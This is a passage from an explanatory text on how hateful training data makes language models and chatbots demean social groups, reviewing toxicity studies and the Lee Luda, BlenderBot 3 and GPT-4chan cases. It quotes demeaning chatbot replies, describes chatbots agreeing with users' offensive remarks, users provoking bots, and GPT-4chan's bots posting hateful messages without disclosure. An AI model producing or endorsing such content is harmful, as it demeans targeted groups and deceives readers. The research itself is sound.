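Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) later made a criticism that applies to most of these lists. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, they object that researchers variously use "harm" to mean what a system does, the effects of that behaviour, or wider effects on society. Their examples include the schemes of Weidinger and Shelby.

The objection is correct, because "hate speech and offensive language" is a kind of output, while "diminished health and well-being" is an effect on a person. Blodgett's definition of denigration includes both, since it covers dehumanising associations in a text and a threatened sense of security among the people it describes.

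In Shelby's scheme, the scissors remark can therefore count both as demeaning and as diminished well-being, although the second is an effect of the first. Combining the two also makes testing harder. A tester can count the demeaning replies among 1,000 by reading them, but would have to study readers to count how many were distressed. Two testers might also agree on what a reply says but disagree about whether it is harmful, because one is judging the text and the other is guessing at its effects. Corvi and colleagues respond by defining demeaning as an act that a system performs in producing an utterance, and harm as the effect of that act.

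Shelby and colleagues wrote for practitioners trying to anticipate problems. They warn that their categories overlap and that one system can cause several harms at once, and about 80% of the articles they reviewed described more than one type of harm. Overlap matters little in a checklist, where the main risk is leaving something out, but it makes counts unreliable.

The taxonomies have limits even as checklists. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls Weidinger's and Shelby's invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for assessing the risks of a particular application. It gives the example of false information, which may be a high risk when a user asks about politics but a low one in creative writing. The risk of demeaning speech also depends on the application. A novelist might ask a chatbot to write the line about clumsy cattle for a villain, but the line is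 of no use to a person buying scissors.

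## How hateful text in training data becomes a demeaning reply: experiments of 2018 to 2021

The taxonomies assumed that a model trained on hateful text will imitate it. Between 2018 and 2021, several teams tried to measure how much models do this. Unlike Tay, most of the models they used stopped learning when training ended.

### From a group's name to an insult

In pretraining, a model does best when the probability it gives each possible next token matches how often that token comes next in similar passages. If insults often follow a group's name in the corpus, the model will predict the text better by giving insults a high probability there, even if it has no opinion of the group.

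The hateful share of the text that names a group is a better guide to what a model learns about that group than the hateful share of the whole corpus, which is a poor one. The share in text naming the group can be far larger, because people who hate a group tend to write about it more than everyone else does.

In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, 1% come from a hateful forum. One in 20 of the forum's documents mentions left-handed people, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest.

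- Forum documents naming the group: 10,000 × 1/20 = 500
- Other documents naming the group: 990,000 × 1/1,000 = 990
- The forum's share: 500 ÷ (500 + 990) ≈ 34%

So a forum that makes up 1% of the corpus supplies about a third of the documents that mention left-handed people. Suppose that, among those documents, an insult follows the group's name in 60% of the ones from the forum and 1% of the others. Given only the name, a model that had learned the corpus perfectly would predict an insult next with a probability of 0.34 × 60% + 0.66 × 1%, or about 21%.

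A model usually has more evidence, such as the style of the sentence so far. If that style is ten times as common on the forum as elsewhere, the forum's 500 documents count ten times as heavily, and its share rises to 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 990), or 83%. If the style is ten times as common elsewhere, the share falls to about 5%. The same model can therefore write courteously about left-handed people in an encyclopedia entry and abusively about them in a forum thread. Deleting half of the forum's documents would only lower the original 34% share to about 20%.

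The example has a separate tally for each name, but a real model uses the same parameters for similar contexts. Training on abuse of one group may therefore well make the model more likely to produce abuse of another.

### Dialogue corpora and the models trained on them

In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), presented at a conference in 2018, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues compared the amount of hate speech in conversations with the amount in a model's replies. They took the classifier that Davidson's team had built from labelled tweets and ran it over four collections of dialogue. They then trained two dialogue models, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter collection, had them reply to conversations set aside from training, and ran the classifier over the replies.

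| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads on politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Technical support chat for the Ubuntu operating system | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED's replies, sampled | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED's replies, sampled | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| HRED's replies, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED's replies, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% |

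"Sampled" means that the software picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampled replies contained about as much hate speech as the Twitter conversations, as the prediction mechanism would suggest. Beam search instead looks for the most probable reply overall, which is almost always bland, so rare material rarely appears. With HRED, the classifier found 4,889 hateful replies under sampling and 38 under beam search, in sets of roughly 750,000. The model's parameters were the same both times, so changing a setting that operators can adjust after training altered the rate of hate speech more than a hundredfold.

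The match between corpus and replies is suggestive, but the same classifier graded both, and it would probably repeat any mistakes it made about tweets when grading imitation tweets. In the Ubuntu chats, it mislabeled "killing" a process, which means stopping a program, as hate speech, and the researchers had to correct the count. They also did not train a model on a cleaner collection for comparison.

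In another experiment, Henderson and colleagues kept the training text the same and varied the word embeddings. Many models of the time started with ready-made embeddings, and other researchers had produced a version with weaker gender associations. Henderson and colleagues trained one language model with each version, gave both models 100 occupations that people stereotype as male or female, and counted the gendered words that followed. After stereotypically male occupations, 75.5% of those words were male with the ordinary embeddings and 74.4% with the adjusted ones. After stereotypically female occupations, the figures were 71.5% and 69.6%. The model with the adjusted embeddings probably relearned the associations from the text.

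### Regard for different groups

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, tested whether a model writes differently about different groups. They wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect, such as "was known for", and five about occupation, such as "worked as". The subject of each opening was a woman, a man, or a Black, White, gay or straight person. GPT-2 and an older Google model each produced 500 continuations for every group and type of opening.

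Counting hostile words would have missed much of the demeaning text the models produced. One version of GPT-2 wrote that a Black man worked as "a pimp for 15 years" and that a White man worked as a police officer, a judge and the president of the United States. Sentiment-scoring programs, which measure how positive or negative the wording is overall, rated a sentence like the one about the pimp as neutral.

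Sheng and colleagues introduced a measure called regard, which is how positively or negatively a text leads readers to see the group it mentions. Sentiment and regard can be opposite. For example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but makes XYZ look good. Three people labelled each of 360 continuations for both sentiment and regard, with "XYZ" in place of the group so that their own views of it would not affect the labels. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.95 for the openings about respect but only 0.70 for those about occupation, where a neutrally worded job title can be very demeaning.

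A classifier trained on these labels then scored the rest. GPT-2's continuations showed more negative regard for Black people than for White people, and for gay people than for straight people. They showed more negative regard for women than for men after openings about occupation, but the reverse after openings about respect. The classifier was weak, since it learned from only 212 examples and was right a little under 80% of the time, but the differences by race and sexual orientation were at least in the same direction for both types of opening.

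Regard is closer to demeaning than toxicity is, because it concerns how a group looks to the reader and not how rude the text is. Even so, a model demeans Black people by tending to give them worse roles than White people over hundreds of continuations, which is more than any individual user sees. One sentence about a Black man with an illegal job does not demean them.

Google's model treated the groups more evenly than GPT-2 did. The models differed in both training corpus and architecture, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

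### Toxic text and where it came from

In their unprompted test, Gehman and colleagues mainly measured expected maximum toxicity. They drew n passages at random from the 10,000 that a model had written, recorded the highest toxicity score, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the results. For GPT-2, the average was 0.65 with n = 100. Because the measure uses only the highest score in each sample, it rises with n even when the model stays the same.

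For the prompted test, they took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale because toxic sentences are rare. They cut each sentence in two and had the models continue the first half. Each of the five models produced at least one extremely toxic continuation, scoring about 0.9, for some 1,225 of these openings. Many of those openings were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to begin a stock phrase, such as "full of", that often ends in an obscenity.

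The models followed the tone of the opening more closely than the human writers had. In the original sentences, the toxicity of the two halves was almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08. This is partly an artefact of selection, since a sentence chosen for being toxic overall must have a toxic second half if its first half is mild. But *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a language model of that name and used the same sentences, also reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely tracked that of the prompt. It suggests that large models are sometimes too strongly influenced by the prompt.

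The low toxicity of a model called CTRL-WIKI is only weak evidence that training text determines how toxic a model is. Given only a start marker, CTRL-WIKI was clearly less toxic than the other four models tested. Gehman and colleagues at one point describe it as trained only on Wikipedia. But according to their own description of the set-up, it is the same model as CTRL, another of the five, run with a marker that calls for text in the style of Wikipedia. Its low score therefore shows how much context can change the output of a single set of parameters. The difference also shrank when CTRL-WIKI had to continue a non-toxic half-sentence. Over 25 attempts, the chance of at least one toxic result was 44%, against 48% for GPT-2.

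Gehman and colleagues then scored the corpora with Perspective, and 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's own corpus scored 0.5 or more. GPT-2's corpus had about twice the rate of OpenWebText, which imitates it, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities when building the original.

Both corpora consist of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers matched the page addresses in OpenWebText with archived Reddit posts and published ratings of news sites. At least 3% of its documents, about 212,000, had appeared as links in communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). OpenAI's corpus came without addresses, so the researchers searched it for near-copies of OpenWebText documents and found that about 29% of the two corpora overlapped. At least 63,000 of the overlapping documents had circulated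 in banned or quarantined communities, including 4,000 in one called WhiteRights. At least 12% of the overlapping documents from rated news sites came from sites with low or mixed reliability.

These are minimum figures, since most of GPT-2's corpus had no match. A page shared in a racist community is not necessarily racist, since members also link to ordinary news stories. On average, though, the pages shared there were substantially more toxic than the rest.

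GPT-2's corpus was small and partly selected by Reddit users' votes. Later models learned mainly from Common Crawl, a vast and largely unselected copy of the web. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined a random 1% of its files from late 2020, about 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. A neural network flagged 5.24% of the pages as hate speech, the Davidson classifier flagged 4.02%, and 6.38% had at least three matches with a list of hateful terms.

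The three methods each flagged roughly 5% of pages, but they flagged different pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than it seems. The word list caught racial slurs. The Davidson classifier also picked up debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories, and many of the pages the neural network flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. A detector that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless pages would give a similar total even if the crawl contained almost no hate speech.

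Developers often clean training data by training a small language model on Wikipedia and using it to measure each page's perplexity, which is roughly how poorly the model predicts the text. They treat pages with high perplexity as low quality. Luccioni and Viviano tested this method by dividing their sample into thirds by perplexity. In the third with the lowest perplexity, the share of pages with ten or more sexual terms fell from 0.73% to 0.08%, but the neural network still flagged 5.77% of pages for hate speech, slightly more than in the sample as a whole. A fluent essay in favour of racial supremacy may well have low perplexity, because perplexity measures whether a page reads like an encyclopedia.

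### Why rare replies matter

All these rates are small, but they add up over a public chatbot's many replies. Suppose each reply has a probability p of demeaning a group, independently of the others. A single reply is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n replies in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one demeaning reply is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reply has a 0.001 probability of being demeaning, the chance of at least one demeaning reply is about 2.5% in 25 replies and 63% in 1,000. A tester needs about 3,000 replies with no demeaning ones to be 95% confident that the probability per reply is below 0.001.

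Under the same formula, GPT-2's 33% chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts corresponds to a p of about 1.6% per passage. That is less alarming than 33% but still high for a product. *GLaM* calls even one toxic suggestion in 100 very problematic for applications.

In practice p depends on the question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query i its own probability pᵢ, so that the chance of at least one bad output becomes

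1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

They found that a few queries often account for much of the risk. For example, a chatbot might demean left-handed people every time someone asks about scissors and never otherwise. If one question in 1,000 is about scissors, the average p is 0.001, as before. But a tester whose questions don't mention scissors will find nothing, however often she runs them, while a left-handed customer who asks for a pair will be insulted the first time. Real cases are less extreme, but one would expect demeaning replies to cluster around questions that mention a group, and the group's members are likely to ask many of those questions.

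Jones and colleagues propose using the most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast the risk across a larger number of queries. In experiments on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not try the method on demeaning replies, where the hard part may be deciding which replies count as demeaning.

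### What conversation adds

A chatbot can demean a group without producing one hostile word, simply by agreeing with a user who has. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, distinguish three ways in which a chatbot can do harm:

- **the instigator effect**, which they also name after Tay, where the chatbot itself produces harmful content
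- **the yea-sayer effect**, named after the early chatbot ELIZA, which turned users' own words back on them, where the chatbot goes along with something harmful that the user wrote
- **the impostor effect**, where it gives bad advice in a dangerous situation, such as a medical emergency

The impostor effect, which covers bad medical advice, matters little here because such advice seldom demeans a group. The instigator effect is named after Tay, an awkward example because users dictated many of its worst tweets. Dinan and colleagues illustrate the yea-sayer effect with Microsoft's Zo, which replied "Heck women:(" when a user told it that women exaggerate their problems at work.

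In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads, deliberately including many with offensive comments, and had two models reply to each: GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Five paid workers judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the comments before it.

The human users agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of inoffensive ones. Both models agreed less often overall, but were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. The workers did not judge agreement very consistently, but an automated analysis of five million threads found a similar pattern among human users.

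Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply, so the replies come mainly from people who approve. If so, the training data underrepresents disapproval, and counting the hateful documents in it would not reveal this. Replies such as "I know, right?" teach the model to agree with offensive comments, but they are harmless by themselves, so a filter that reads each comment separately will keep them.

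DialoGPT shows that filtering training data by phrase can reduce profanity but still leave insults that contain none. Its developers removed threads containing offensive phrases before training. Workers judged 179 of its 2,000 replies offensive, against 389 of GPT-3's. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, against 40% of GPT-3's. The filter made DialoGPT much less profane and perhaps less offensive, though the two models differ in many other ways. Most of DialoGPT's offensive replies were aimed at individuals or women, so the study provides less evidence about other groups.

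A chatbot trained to be warm and encouraging may also encourage people who make offensive comments. BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, was trained first on Reddit and then on about 5,000 polite conversations between paid workers. In a test on 250 offensive threads, human judges found 14% of its replies offensive, compared with 26% of DialoGPT's. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment in 26% of cases, compared with 21% for DialoGPT.

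Dinan and colleagues also ran automatic tests, with 180 conversations in each of several settings. When the user was pleasant, at least one of three tools flagged 9% of DialoGPT's replies and 13% of GPT-2's. When the user was abusive, these rates rose to 44% and 41%. The tools were crude. Of the examples labelled unsafe in a test set, a list of bad words caught only 7% and Perspective caught 35%.

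In another test they gave the chatbots 510 statements of the form "X are Y", where X was a group and Y a negative adjective. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree. Downvoting is how Reddit users mark down a comment, so the phrase almost certainly came from the training data. A program that looked for negation counted these replies as possible disagreements because they contained the word "don't".

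### Cause and correlation

Dinan and colleagues warn that "searching for causes only in the data would be too simplistic", and one of their results supports this. Kuki, a chatbot built largely on handwritten rules, had not learned its replies from a corpus, yet at least one tool flagged 27% of its replies to abusive users. In many of the clearest cases, it had repeated some or all of what the user typed. They also point to how developers judged such systems, usually by how human or engaging they seemed, which did not reward a chatbot for declining to join in the abuse.

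The best evidence from these years that training text causes toxic output is still the further training of GPT-2 by Gehman and colleagues, because they varied the kind of document used. Before this further training, about 1.6% of unprompted passages were toxic. Training on toxic documents raised the rate to about 10%, and training on non-toxic ones lowered it to about 0.4%, by the same backward calculation as before. This leaves little doubt that the text used late in training affects a model's output. The experiment cannot show how much a small amount of hateful text contributes when it is scattered through an enormous corpus. Researchers later tested this by training models from scratch on different text.

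Most of the remaining evidence is correlational. Henderson and colleagues found similar rates of hateful text in a corpus and in a model's replies. Luccioni and Viviano found hateful pages in a crawl but didn't train a model on them. Both results fit the prediction mechanism, and it would be surprising if the hateful text had no effect. But neither gives a reason to think that removing a particular forum would have prevented a particular reply.

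Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the mechanism in more detail in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, although for stereotypes rather than hate speech. They used OLMo 7B, a model whose developers publish its entire training corpus. They counted how often male and female words appeared alongside 220 occupations in samples of the corpus, and compared the results with more than three million continuations. The base model reproduced the pattern in the corpus and slightly exaggerated the shortage of women. The versions with post-training did so less, but they answered questions while the base model completed sentences, so the results are not fully comparable.

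Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed a later and smaller OLMo model through successive stages of its training. They used pairs of sentences such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and checked which the model found more probable. To measure the association between two words x and y in the corpus they used pointwise mutual information,

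log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) P(y))],

which is zero when the words appear together as often as chance would predict and positive when they do so more often. At the start of training, the model's preferences had no relation to these associations. A positive correlation appeared within the first few thousand steps, and the preference for stereotypes grew most in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning to write fluently. Later stages, including post-training, changed it little.

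This is still a correlation, but it is more persuasive because the association with the corpus was absent before training began. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining. Their other results make that look difficult. When they compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of text, changing the mixture raised some kinds of stereotyping and lowered others. Ten models that differed only in random factors, such as their starting point, diverged by up to 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance, so the training text is not the only influence.

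Post-training has reduced toxicity more than it has changed these preferences. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity figure fell from 20% to 3% on non-toxic prompts, a large improvement on the models of 2020, but only from 99% to 63% on toxic prompts. They define the figure loosely, so the difference between versions is more informative than the percentages themselves. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that four small post-trained models from the Llama and Qwen families gave toxic responses to 34–40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

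Further training can also reverse the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested open models before and after further training on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. On 1,200 toxic prompts, average toxicity rose from 18% to 42%. When the system prompt forbade toxic content, it rose from 13% to 41%. The extra training was meant to improve results on problems such as mathematics, so it probably did not teach the models much new abuse. More likely, it weakened the restraint that post-training had added, and the patterns from pretraining were still there.

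## Chatbots built on private messages, Reddit and 4chan, 2020 to 2022

Most of the experiments described so far took place in laboratories, but between December 2020 and August 2022, three systems trained on text from known sources also demeaned social groups in public. A South Korean start-up built Lee Luda from private messages, Meta built BlenderBot 3 on a model trained partly on Reddit, and a YouTuber trained GPT-4chan on the 4chan board whose users had baited Tay.

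### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users before Scatter Lab suspended it about 20 days later, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). Luda told one user that it "really hates" lesbians and found them disgusting. TNW's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) adds that it used a racial slur for Black people and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them". South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* quotes an exchange in which Luda said it would "rather die" than live with a disability.

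The text behind these replies came from private messages, not a hateful forum. Scatter Lab collected them through Science of Love, an app that estimated how fond two people were of each other from their conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Press reports put the collection at 10 billion messages, mostly between young couples. The country's privacy regulator later counted 9.4 billion from about 600,000 people, an average of nearly 16,000 each. Most were probably mundane. In the sample chat in *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of slides from Hanyang University about Scatter Lab's technology, two people arrange to eat rice cakes.

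Luda chose its replies from a store of sentences that people had written. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports the regulator's finding that the store held about 100 million KakaoTalk sentences by women in their twenties, roughly 1% of the messages collected. In Yoon's account, the program first turned the recent conversation into an embedding and used it to retrieve stored replies that might fit. A second model then scored these candidates, and Luda sent the one with the highest score. Scatter Lab had trained the scoring model on examples people had labelled, apparently for how sensible and specific each reply was, and a contemptuous reply can be both.

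With this design, a harmless sentence could become demeaning. Suppose a woman wrote "Ugh, I can't stand them" to her boyfriend about cockroaches. If a user asks Luda about left-handed people, the program may retrieve that sentence because it makes sense as an answer. The sentence insults left-handed people only when paired with the question, so a filter that checked stored sentences one at a time would have had no grounds for removing it.

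Luda's "Yuck, I really hate them" could have originated this way. The racial slur must have been in the private messages, because Luda only sent stored sentences, and Scatter Lab's screening missed this contempt. Yoon reports that the company removed duplicate replies, poor ones and those that did not suit Luda's persona. It had also blocked certain keywords, but its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, conceded in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) that keyword filters cannot prevent every inappropriate conversation.

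Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the women who wrote the messages had expressed contempt for these groups. The retrieval and scoring models had learned from billions of messages which replies tend to follow which remarks. If people in those conversations often answered a mention of lesbians with disgust, the models would have learned to prefer such answers. Scatter Lab soon decided that it would discard both the database and the conversation model once the official investigations ended, Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. According to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021), lawyers for about 400 people who were suing the company asked a court to preserve the database. They wanted it as evidence about privacy, though it would also have been the best evidence about the hate speech.

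#### Whether users taught it

The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) gives a different explanation, that users trained Luda to produce hate speech through a personalisation feature. Kim denied that Luda was a repeat of Tay. He said that users' conversations did not go into Luda's learning system immediately, and that the company would add them gradually, with signals about which replies were acceptable.

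Kim had an interest in saying that the system was under control, but his account also leaves Scatter Lab with more of the blame, because it rules out the excuse that users corrupted a clean program. The regulator's findings support his account. People talked to Luda on Facebook Messenger, while its stored replies came from KakaoTalk, so an insult typed to Luda would not have been added to the store automatically.

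Users could still influence which sentence Luda picked. Some shared tips for drawing it into sexual conversations, and others may have looked for questions that produced bigoted answers. In one exchange about transgender people, Luda complained that the user kept asking the same question. As with Tay, users chose which exchanges to capture and share, so the screenshots are evidence of what Luda could say but not of how often it said it.

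South Koreans argued over who was responsible, much as Tay's critics had. Yonhap quotes Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the car-sharing company Socar, who blamed Scatter Lab for releasing a service that fell short of social consensus and wanted the company to correct its biased data. Namgung Hoon, who ran Kakao Games, replied that Luda was not to blame for reflecting young people's prejudices. Namgung may be right about where the prejudice came from, but that does little to excuse the company, which took remarks that women had written for one reader and used them as replies to hundreds of thousands of strangers.

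#### The sanction and the relaunch

On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports that the commission found eight violations of privacy law. Scatter Lab's privacy policies had mentioned "new service development", but the commission held that people who logged in to a dating-advice app could not have expected that phrase to include building a chatbot. The company had also left names, phone numbers and addresses in the training text, and had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

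It was the first time South Korea had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. All eight violations concerned personal data, so none of the penalty was for what Luda had said about minorities. If everyone had consented to the use of their data, Luda could have made the same remarks from the same database without breaking the privacy act.

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda on its own platform on 27 October 2022. The new version generated its replies with Luda Gen 1, a 2.3-billion-parameter model similar in design to GPT-2. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the company replaced identifying details in the training data with pseudonyms, and added software to detect abusive users and a system to penalise them.

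The new design protected privacy more than it protected the groups Luda had demeaned. A program that composes its own sentences is less likely to repeat someone's address word for word, but it can still learn contemptuous language from the messages. Yoon considers stored replies easier to control because a developer can delete a bad one, whereas a generative model needs further training to make it safe.

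In the company's own random sample, 99.56% of the new Luda's replies were safe, just above its target of 99%. If each reply carried the same independent risk, a user who received 300 replies would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply. Lee's figures suggest that some users had more than 300 exchanges on their first day. "Unsafe" presumably also covers sexual and other unsuitable replies, so the chance of seeing a demeaning one would be lower.

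### OPT-175B and BlenderBot 3

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 so that researchers could examine a language model about as large and capable as GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe a training corpus of about 180 billion tokens drawn from books, news, web pages, Wikipedia and an archive of Reddit discussions. They say that Reddit was a primary source and that its discussions were unmoderated. They applied no measures against toxicity because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3.

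Zhang and colleagues gave OPT-175B 10,000 of the half-sentences that Gehman's team had collected and had it continue each one 25 times. It produced toxic text more often than OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. It was also better than GPT-3 at detecting racist and sexist statements. Given a few labelled examples and the option to answer "neither", OPT-175B scored 0.81 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and GPT-3 scored 0.67. Zhang's team suspects that training on a great deal of hateful text makes a model both more likely to produce it and better at detecting it.

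That guess is reasonable, and the two results together support it better than either would alone. But the team reports no version of OPT-175B trained without Reddit, and the three models differed in many other ways. The researchers also mention that OpenAI may have added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 they could access, which would make OPT-175B look worse by comparison. Their stereotyping tests were inconclusive. OPT-175B favoured the stereotyped sentence slightly more often than GPT-3 on one test (69.5% against 67.2%) and slightly less often on the other (59.9% against 60.8%).

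Zhang and colleagues judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and advised anyone using the model to add protections or, in some cases, to avoid it. Three months later, on 5 August 2022, Meta released a chatbot built on the model as a free research demonstration for adults in the United States.

In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a chatbot that first chose whether to search the web or consult its notes about the user. If it searched, it wrote a query and copied a relevant passage from the results. It then generated a reply from the conversation and whatever it had found. Hateful text could therefore reach a reply through OPT-175B's original training, a web page or the user. In post-training, the team used mainly curated conversations and question-answering tasks, but mixed in some pretraining material to preserve the model's general language ability.

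This training helped in most situations. The team tested BlenderBot 3 without its safety filters and counted the replies that at least one of three automatic tools flagged as unsafe. The table compares these results with those for OPT-175B, which received instructions but no example dialogues, and the first BlenderBot, a much smaller model from 2020.

| User's messages | First BlenderBot | OPT-175B | BlenderBot 3 |
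|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.8% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Typical of real conversations | 15.6% | 12.8% | 4.4% |
| Unsafe | 26.1% | 38.9% | 21.7% |
| Unsafe and meant to provoke | 16.1% | 22.2% | 27.8% |

BlenderBot 3 did best of the three chatbots except when users tried to provoke it, when it did worst. In another test, a classifier flagged 43% of BlenderBot 3's replies to hateful statements as offensive, compared with 70% of OPT-175B's. Adding a few example dialogues to OPT-175B's prompt, without further training, also lowered its rate to 43%.

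The first BlenderBot's rate on the same test was 6.5%. It was also trained on Reddit text before its training on polite conversations, so Reddit text alone cannot explain the much higher rates of the later models. Model size, the rest of the corpus and the later stages of training may all matter, and Meta's comparison does not separate their effects.

#### What the safety layers missed

For the public demonstration, Meta added a separate classifier and a list of suspect keywords. Both checked the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If either check flagged the message or the reply, the chatbot changed the subject. It used prepared messages for a few topics, such as self-harm and COVID-19. Users could also mark a reply as rude or inappropriate.

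Within days, BlenderBot 3 was repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories (Bloomberg, 2022). One was the claim that Jewish people control the world's economy, according to *Meta’s Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Spews ‘Unacceptable’ Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory* (Ghermezian, 2022). This claim can be made without slurs or rude words, so keyword lists and toxicity classifiers can both miss it.

In the first days of BlenderBot 3, the public could influence a particular reply but had not yet been able to change the model's parameters. Shuster and colleagues state that Meta would retrain the model in large batches and did not update it during conversations. Bloomberg placed the episode in a line of chatbots, beginning with Tay, that learn from the public and turn reactionary, but that explanation does not fit those first days.

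Meta planned to have the model learn from users later, and had studied how hostile users might spoil the process. In a simulation where trolls supplied half the data, ordinary training produced a system with an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was helpful. The best method, which looked for users who misbehaved repeatedly as well as for individual bad messages, cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Studying this was a sensible precaution after Tay, but such methods could not remove what the model had already learned from its original corpus.

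Meta defended the release. Its director of fundamental AI research pointed out that users had to be over 18, acknowledge that the chatbot might make offensive statements, and agree not to provoke them deliberately (Pineau, 2022). Like other warnings, these conditions protect users but not the groups the chatbot describes.

Meta's early figures from the demonstration probably understate the share of offensive replies. Users marked 0.16% of the large model's messages as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 out of 9,197, but they gave feedback of any kind on only about 7% of messages. A user who believed the conspiracy theory would also have had little reason to report it.

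### GPT-4chan

Researchers had collected text from 4chan's /pol/ board before anyone trained a chatbot on it. In *4chan & 8chan embeddings*, Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw (2020) gathered more than 30 million messages from /pol/ and its counterpart on another site, 8chan. They trained word embeddings on these messages and released the embeddings for studying toxic language and improving hate-speech detectors.

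In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, released GPT-4chan. He made it by further training GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about three and a half years of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. Kilcher then let bots running the model post there. They wrote some 30,000 messages over a few days without disclosing that they were bots. Many of the messages were racist, antisemitic or misogynistic, like the posts they imitated. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for anyone to download.

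Kilcher called the project a prank and challenged critics to name a person it had harmed. He argued that people who visit /pol/ already see messages like these all day, and that a bot writing in the same style hardly changes the experience. He also pointed out that GPT-4chan did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The test result is irrelevant to whether the model demeans anyone. The argument about the board's regular readers is stronger, but it leaves out any harm to the standing of the groups the posts attack. Kilcher also could not know who was reading, or where people would use the copies of the model they downloaded.

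Percy Liang and Rob Reich, both of Stanford University, wrote an open letter condemning the deployment, and more than 300 researchers and others signed it. Liang and Reich accepted that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but they objected to Kilcher's use of the model to post hateful messages deceptively. Hugging Face switched off the model's online demonstration and later blocked downloads, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

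GPT-4chan is better evidence about causes than the other two systems, because it can be compared with GPT-J, the same model before it was trained on /pol/. The main difference between the two is the additional text. Gehman's team had made a similar comparison, with more careful measurements, when they trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents. But Kilcher's bots were replying to hateful threads, so some of the 30,000 messages might have been abusive even if GPT-J had generated them.

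Like the experiment on GPT-2, GPT-4chan provides little evidence about the effect of a few hateful posts in a large corpus. Later researchers studied this effect by adding controlled amounts of 4chan text to pretraining data.

### How far the text explains the replies

| | Lee Luda, first version | BlenderBot 3 | GPT-4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
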